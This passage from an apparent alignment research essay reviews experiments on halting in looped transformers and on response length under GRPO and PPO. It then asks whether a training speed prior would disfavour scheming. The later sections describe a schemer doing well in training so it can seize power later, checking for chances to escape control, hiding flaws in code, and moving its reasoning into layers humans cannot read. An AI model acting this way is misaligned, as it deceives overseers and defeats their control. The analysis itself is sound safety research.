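Kuo and colleagues used a more direct form of reinforcement learning, which they call RL-Halting, to train looped transformers with up to 20 loops. For each example, they drew one stopping time from the halting distribution, trained the network only on its answer at that loop, and rewarded the halting unit with the negative loss. The objective had no ponder cost, but it included an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001, which can add at most 0.003 over 20 loops.

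The networks learned to add binary numbers of up to 19 digits, and the test used numbers of 20 to 60 digits. The table compares RL-Halting with other ways of setting the number of loops in training. The "best loop" column gives the accuracy at the loop that did best, which Kuo and colleagues found by using the correct answers. The last column gives the standard deviation of that accuracy across training runs, in percentage points.

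| Loops in training | Accuracy at best loop | Accuracy with own stopping rule | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 |
| One per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 |
| One per digit, give or take up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 |
| PonderNet-style halting | 29.4% | – | 15.1 |
| RL-Halting | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 |

RL-Halting learned to use more loops for longer numbers. It was also the most accurate method on two of three other tasks. On the third, copying a sequence, its accuracy was 43.2% at the best loop, compared with 68.7% for one loop per symbol.

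PonderNet-style halting often put nearly all its probability on one loop, even with an entropy weight of 0.01. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the familiar feedback between halting probability and training causes this. But RL-Halting, which draws one loop at random, gives each loop the same weight on average as PonderNet's weighted sum, so the feedback should affect it too. RL-Halting also collapsed when they removed its entropy bonus.

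That collapse matters here because the run had no penalty for extra steps. The network settled on a small number of loops, and its accuracy on longer numbers fell to 12.5%. A native speed prior could explain this, but so could the way the halting unit was initialized. Kuo and colleagues mention no starting bias, and without one the network would at first stop after about two loops. Only one example in 512 would reach loop 10, or about one every eight updates, so the later loops would receive almost no training. Since a bonus of at most 0.003 prevented the collapse, any speed prior that caused it must have been weak. Repeating the run with a halting unit initialized to stop at late loops would help separate the two explanations.

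### A gate that moved to earlier loops

Marchenko and colleagues also found that their larger looped language model stopped earlier as reinforcement learning progressed. They trained it on mathematics problems for 140 updates, using a method that spreads the reward for an answer over all four loops. The average probability of exiting at the last loop fell from 0.29 to 0.21 by update 60 and to 0.05 by update 95, and was about 0.03 from update 106 onward.

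Their explanation starts from the training objective. For each token the model has written, the objective contains

A × (p_1 ln q_1 + p_2 ln q_2 + p_3 ln q_3 + p_4 ln q_4),

where p_n is the probability of exiting at loop n and q_n is the probability that loop n gives to that token. A is the advantage, which is positive if the response earned more than the average for that problem and negative if it earned less. Training tries to raise the whole expression. If A is negative, it can do so by making the token less likely, as intended, or by moving exit probability to loops that already gave the token a low probability. In this run, later loops gave the written tokens higher probabilities at every update, so bad responses pushed the gate towards earlier loops.

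Suppose a token in a wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 after loop 1 and 0.8 after loop 4. If A is −1, exiting at loop 1 contributes 0.69 to the objective and exiting at loop 4 contributes 0.22. Training therefore pushes the gate to exit early, although this does not make the answer right. If later loops had given the written tokens lower probabilities, the same gradient would have favoured late exits.

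The explanation is plausible but incomplete. For correct answers, the same term pushes the gate towards the last loop. The advantages within each group of responses add up to zero, so the pushes from right and wrong answers would roughly cancel if the answers were otherwise alike. The wrong answers must have carried more weight, perhaps because they were longer or because the loops disagreed more about them. Marchenko and colleagues don't report how right and wrong answers compared.

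The run did not save computation. Going from four loops to one would save at most three quarters of the work per token, but the average response grew from 521 tokens to 6,528 by update 120, when three quarters of responses were reaching the length limit. The average reward was 0.69 over updates 61 to 80 but fell to 0.23 over the last 20 updates. The shift to earlier loops was therefore most likely an artefact of the objective.

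In a second run, the team blocked the gradient through the exit probabilities, and the probability of the last loop stayed between 0.28 and 0.31. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 25.8% to 74.6%, compared with 41.8% at the end of the first run. The team also changed several other settings, including how they averaged the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking the gradient.

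### When a language model stops writing

A language model ends its response by producing a special end token. Every token before that requires another pass through the network, so the length of the response is a kind of running time. In the usual reinforcement learning set-up, the model earns a reward for a correct final answer, with no discounting and no explicit penalty for length.

In the best-known result from such training, the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew steadily longer as its reasoning improved. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning without first training the model on worked examples. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the algorithm, GRPO, may have caused part of this growth, which many researchers took as a sign of developing abilities such as self-correction.

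GRPO samples a group of responses to each question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO then averages over the tokens of each response, which penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in several popular implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. When they removed the averaging and the division by standard deviation from GRPO, wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer, and reasoning performance did not drop.

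*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. The growth in R1-Zero's output length may therefore come partly from the averaging and partly from longer reasoning that led to better answers, which makes it weak evidence against a native speed prior.

### Shorter answers without a length penalty

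Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that length falls when a model can solve its training problems at least occasionally, and rises when it nearly always fails. For PPO, they show that the average loss for a response of T tokens is roughly proportional to

−R / (T × (1 − λ)),

where R has the same sign as the reward and λ (lambda) controls how far back from the end the reward reaches. With λ at the usual 0.95, this is about 20 tokens. If R is 1, the expression is −0.02 for 1,000 tokens and −0.002 for 10,000, so the shorter correct answer has the lower loss. If R is −0.5, the values are 0.01 and 0.001, and the longer wrong answer has the lower loss.

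Fatemi and colleagues consider Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO too simple, but the T in the Fatemi formula also comes from averaging over tokens. Without that averaging, the formula's main term would not depend on length. The formula also compares values of the loss, whereas training follows the loss's gradient, so it suggests which way length might change but doesn't prove that it must.

Their experiments fit the prediction. When a small reasoning model was trained with PPO on four problems it never solved, its responses became longer. When it was trained on three sets of four problems that it solved between 16% and 38% of the time, accuracy rose and responses became shorter. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight problems cut its average response across four tests from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but accuracy on one test fell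 from 84.2% to 81.0%.

These reductions happened without an explicit length penalty, but training still discouraged long responses, so a native speed prior isn't needed to explain them. The averaging favoured short correct answers. The reward was −1 for a response with no final answer in the required format and −0.5 for a wrong answer, so a response that ran out of room before answering got the lowest reward. Long responses were also wrong more often, partly because the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself.

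One GRPO run, on four unsolvable problems, is harder to explain. When every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, and the only remaining term is a KL penalty for departing from the original model. Yet responses of fewer than 80 tokens soon appeared. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty, which would be another implicit ponder cost. But an unchanged model has no KL penalty at any length, so something else must have started the change. The run is worth repeating without the KL penalty.

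Explicit rewards for brevity have clearer effects. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the other correct answers to the same problem, which significantly reduced length with little loss of accuracy. Training with a low cap on length had only a marginal effect. *Walk Before You Run!* (2025) rewarded unused length, but only once every sampled answer to a question was correct.

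### Length in 2026 without a charge

Recent results from training without a length penalty are mixed. In Marchenko and colleagues' second run, the average response grew from 329 tokens to 1,979 as accuracy rose. *R²PO* (2026) measured a smaller change after 100 updates of GRPO. On 100 school arithmetic questions, correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers were much longer than correct ones in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO's averaging, although harder questions may account for some of that gap.

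*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the opposite trend in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares whole responses instead of single tokens. GSPO also averages over length, but it discards many more tokens from its updates, and those that remain come mostly from correct answers. Averaging favours short correct answers, so responses tend to get shorter during training.

A native speed prior should push in the same direction under both algorithms. The balance between correct and wrong answers in each update more easily explains the opposite trends. A cleaner test would remove the division by length, the KL penalty and the discount, set the length cap far above any normal response, and use questions on which extra reasoning neither helps nor hurts.

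## What halting results can show about ordinary networks and about scheming

A scheming model, one that does well in training so that it can gain power later, would also do extra reasoning that neither helps nor hurts its answers. If training favours speed, it should therefore disfavour scheming.

### What scheming would cost

Carlsmith describes the extra reasoning a schemer must do. It must get from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. It must also check, often and accurately enough, whether it could now escape human control or seize power. If it works against its overseers in the meantime, for instance by hiding weaknesses in code it writes, it has to plan these acts and cover them up.

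He thinks a model may easily decide to scheme, but that finding a safe moment to act could take much more thought when humans monitor the model and set traps for it. He compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into revealing such plans. The people most worried about scheming tend to expect it to require little extra thought, often because they imagine a model far more sophisticated than its overseers.

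Extra reasoning could lower the reward by using resources that the task needs, but halting experiments in which extra steps don't lower the reward are evidence only about whether gradient descent favours speed regardless of reward. Carlsmith raises that possibility but doesn't argue for it. He does point to evidence for a preference for simplicity, which is that randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions. He also writes that if the preference for speed were strong enough, training might first produce a schemer and then gradually turn it into a model that seeks reward directly, because that model is faster.

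A preference for simplicity might make scheming more likely, because many different goals can motivate scheming and training could produce an especially simple one. To compare this effect with that of the extra computation scheming requires, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs just under 10,000 operations in sequence on each input. If deciding to scheme takes ten of these operations, and work on the task can't begin until they finish, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation. He estimates that a concept like honesty takes up at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, so a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. The real saving is probably smaller, because a schemer also needs to understand honesty.

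Comparing the two percentages assumes that saving a given share of computation influences gradient descent about as much as saving the same share of parameters. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". His best guess is that the disadvantage in speed outweighs the advantage in simplicity, but he thinks both could be too small to matter beside other factors, such as how early training stops. He doesn't find either argument very strong.

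The halting experiments suggest that noise is a serious problem for the argument. Two of Sapunov's Sudoku runs with no penalty on steps reached the same score using 15.5 and 18 steps, a gap about 140 times as large as a 0.1% difference in computation. Even the explicit penalty of 0.001 per step, which removed a third of the steps in other runs, would add only 0.000018 to the objective for 0.1% more computation. To remove such a small amount of reasoning, a native speed prior would have to be much stronger than that penalty, or training would have to be very sensitive to tiny differences.

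### Imposing a speed prior

In 2022, the alignment researchers who wanted designers to add a speed prior suggested several ways to do it. Designers could start with few repetitions of a network and add more until it performs well, penalize a higher average number of repetitions, or reward answers from early layers.

Suppose a looped network may take up to 20 steps, and a task needs 12. A schemer that uses three more steps to plan stays within the limit, so the limit creates no training pressure to remove the planning. A penalty on the average number of steps does create that pressure. An ordinary transformer has only a limit, its number of layers.

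The effect of penalising computation also depends on what is counted. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* distinguishes the number of steps a program runs from the size and depth of an equivalent circuit. A schemer that plans in parallel with its work on the task needs a larger circuit but not necessarily a deeper one, so penalising depth alone might not reduce its planning.

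Developers already have a reason to limit computation. With enough hardware for a million loops, they can train on 250,000 examples at four loops each, or 200,000 at five. This could lead them to choose faster designs, but that preference comes from the hardware limit, not from gradient descent, which runs with the number of loops already fixed.

Hubinger doubts that a strong speed prior would be practical. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger thinks larger models let simpler algorithms run for longer, so continued scaling favours simplicity over speed. Hubinger also points out that the smallest model able to fit its training data tends to do worst on new data. Rohin Shah replies that current models don't fit their training data anyway.

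Hubinger has also argued that the smallest circuit for a task might be deceptive. A fast network may work by searching for another algorithm, and a quick search tends to find algorithms that are easy to reach rather than the fastest ones. The speed prior would then apply to the search but not to the algorithm it finds. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* raises doubts about his proof.

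In a forum discussion of how to build a speed prior, one participant suggested ACT because it lets gradient descent adjust the number of steps. Another objected that late steps could enlarge their outputs to make up for their small weight in the average. The first wondered whether this would be hard when all steps share weights, and the other replied that the network could count its steps. Graves had already observed this trick, and PonderNet's objective prevents it. But any penalty on steps still applies only to the steps it counts. A schemer could do more reasoning within a step without increasing the penalty, or hold back its progress on the task to get more steps.

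### A bias towards minimal depth

Some researchers think deep learning already favours shallow solutions. In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) trained image classifiers of various depths. After each layer, they assigned every training image to the class whose average internal state was closest to the image's own. They defined a network's effective depth as the first layer at which this worked almost perfectly. In CIFAR-10 networks with eight or more hidden layers, it worked almost perfectly at every layer from the eighth onwards, and adding layers hardly changed the effective depth. The training objective scored only the final answer, so this is better evidence for a speed prior than early answers from a network trained to give them.

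But this result comes from small image classifiers trained with weight decay, and Galanti and colleagues say the networks' effective depth was not necessarily the lowest possible. Effective depth also depended on the data. In a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits, it rose from five to ten when they gave 2% of the images random labels. Deeper networks separated the classes more strongly, so the additional layers did change the internal states. Each layer might separate the classes as far as it can because that makes the later layers' work easier. Early separation would then lower the loss, and no preference for speed would be needed to explain it.

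*Bias of SGD or the Architecture* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that gradient descent causes such effects. It compared networks trained by gradient descent with randomly sampled ones and found that increasing depth had a similar effect on how well both kinds handled new data. It therefore attributes the effect mainly to the architecture. The study measured accuracy on new data, not effective depth, but random sampling would be a useful control for effective depth too. If randomly sampled networks that fit the data also tend to finish early, the bias comes from the architecture and the way weights are sampled.

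Language models don't seem to finish early and leave their remaining layers idle. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer of a 410-million-parameter model rotated the internal state. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made small changes of similar size. The other 0.4% barely changed in those layers, and the ones the team checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each middle layer made a smaller change, which agrees with the earlier finding by Csordás and colleagues that a larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

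Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 models. The part of the loss that depended on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They think many layers produce similar estimates whose errors partly cancel, and suggest the architecture and the data may both encourage this. If so, using every layer lowers the loss, which could hide a weak preference for finishing early. The small image classifiers may have had less to gain from extra layers.

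### Speed, simplicity and parameter norm

A short computation can result from three different biases in training. Training might favour fewer steps for their own sake, networks that need fewer parameters or a shorter description, or networks with a small parameter norm, which is the total size of the weights. The table shows what to expect from each bias when extra computation doesn't affect the loss.

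| What training favours | Ordinary network | Looped network with free steps |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The answer is ready in an early layer | The network stops sooner, wherever it starts |
| Simplicity | The answer is ready early, because each layer has its own weights | No general preference for fewer steps |
| Small parameter norm | Some layers contribute little | The halting unit drifts towards its output at zero weights |

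Speed and simplicity usually favour the same solutions in an ordinary network, but not in a looped one, where extra steps need no extra weights. Looped networks are therefore a better place to look for a speed prior. Simplicity can still affect when they stop, because a rule that always stops at the first step, or one that never stops before the limit, may need fewer parameters than a rule that recognises a finished answer.

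If a bias towards shallow networks came from a preference for speed, it would count against any extra reasoning, including a schemer's. If it came from a preference for simplicity, it could favour scheming by allowing a simpler goal, or disfavour it if the extra reasoning needs its own parameters, as Carlsmith thinks it might.

Starting a looped network at one step could help separate the effect of a speed prior from that of a penalty on parameter norm. If one step is enough and further steps make no difference, a speed prior would keep the network at one step, while weight decay on the halting unit, including its bias, would raise the average to about two.

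Weight decay can also reduce the role of late layers in ordinary transformers. Each layer adds its output to an internal state. Csordás and colleagues explain that at the start of training, all layers have outputs of about the same size, but the state grows from layer to layer, so later layers have less influence on its direction. If the outputs point in unrelated directions, the state after n layers is roughly √n times as long as one output. The 64th layer would then turn the state about half as much as the 16th. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. If late layers change the state only slightly, the reason may therefore be the network's design and the penalty on large weights, rather than a tendency to reach answers early.

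Jacot shows how closely size and depth can be linked in theory. One of his bounds on the size of a network's parameters scores a circuit with n_1, n_2, … , n_L gates in its layers as

(n_1^(2/3) + n_2^(2/3) + … + n_L^(2/3))^(3/2).

A circuit of 1,000 gates scores about 3,162 if it has 10 layers of 100, and 10,000 if it has 100 layers of 10. The measure penalises sequential computation even when the total number of gates stays the same. Jacot suspects this penalty comes from his proof or from the way he measures parameters. He leaves proving that gradient descent finds small circuits to future work. If gradient descent does favour them, ordinary residual networks could have something like a speed prior that looped networks lack.

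### Competition for a limited number of layers

An ordinary transformer runs all its layers whether or not it reasons about scheming, but that reasoning could still make its answers worse. If a task needs 40 layers in sequence and the network has 48, the network can use eight layers for other reasoning first. If the task needs 46, those eight layers of reasoning would leave too few for the task. The loss then penalizes scheming even if gradient descent has no speed prior.

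How much planning interferes with a task depends on how many layers the task leaves free. A model could plan only on easy inputs, where planning doesn't hurt performance. It could also plan in parallel with the task, which would compete for space in each layer without delaying the answer. Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate doesn't account for parallel reasoning or for memory that spares a model from making the same decision repeatedly.

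His choice of 1,000 layers also makes the computation look small. Ten operations take up about one layer, which is 0.1% of that network's depth but would be about 2% of a 48-layer model's. Liu and colleagues' formula comes from comparing separately trained models, but if it also applied to layers diverted to other reasoning within one model, diverting one of the 48 would raise the depth-dependent part of the loss by about 2%. That is probably close to an upper limit for a decision that takes one layer, since the layer could do other work at the same time.

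Csordás and colleagues provide indirect evidence that different computations compete. When their small models had to predict only the answers to mathematics problems, and not the questions too, accuracy on one set of problems longer than those in training rose from 41% to 48% in a standard transformer and from 36% to 63% in a model that reuses its layers. The computations may have competed for parameters as well as layers. All the models did well on problems like those they had trained on, so competition may reduce accuracy mainly on problems near the limit of what a model can do.

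Other results suggest that many models have spare layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* reports underused layers across model sizes, training methods and tasks. Curth and colleagues changed a family relation in a story and traced the effect through the network. Models generally began combining the relations in earlier layers when the chain of relations was longer. More reasoning therefore doesn't always delay the answer, because a network may start sooner. But if extra layers always improve predictions a little, as the averaging account implies, no layer is entirely spare.

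Halting experiments test whether training shortens a computation when the extra steps don't affect the answer. They can't measure how much worse a network's answers would get if scheming competed with the task for layers. That competition could lower reward on hard tasks even if gradient descent has no native speed prior. Testing for it would require giving a network an unrelated second task and measuring how accuracy on the first changes with depth. If a network wide enough for both tasks lost accuracy on the first, and adding layers restored it, that would suggest the tasks had been competing for layers.

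### When the reasoning is written out

Written reasoning has no fixed length, so a model can save computation by leaving out thoughts about scheming. If training penalises each token, a 50-token passage about whether to scheme adds 1% to the penalty for a 5,000-token response. Without a penalty, the passage reduces reward only if it distracts the model or a human reader objects to it. Common reinforcement learning methods complicate this because they can implicitly favour longer wrong answers as well as shorter correct ones.

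Carlsmith mentions that time pressure could make scheming harder, as could requiring models to plan in text that humans can read. These measures could conflict. Pressure to write less might lead a model to stop scheming, or to do the same reasoning within its layers, where humans can't easily read it, and a shorter response wouldn't show which had happened.

A model that writes many tokens can also reuse a decision instead of making it again for each token. The later layers that Csordás and colleagues studied had little effect on future tokens, so a model like theirs would probably need to reach a reusable decision in its earlier layers or write it down. Training could also turn the decision into a habit of performing well, which would take no extra reasoning. Carlsmith notes that gradient descent might then keep the habit and remove the goal that produced it. Checking for a chance to escape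 is harder to replace with a habit, because the answer can change with the situation.
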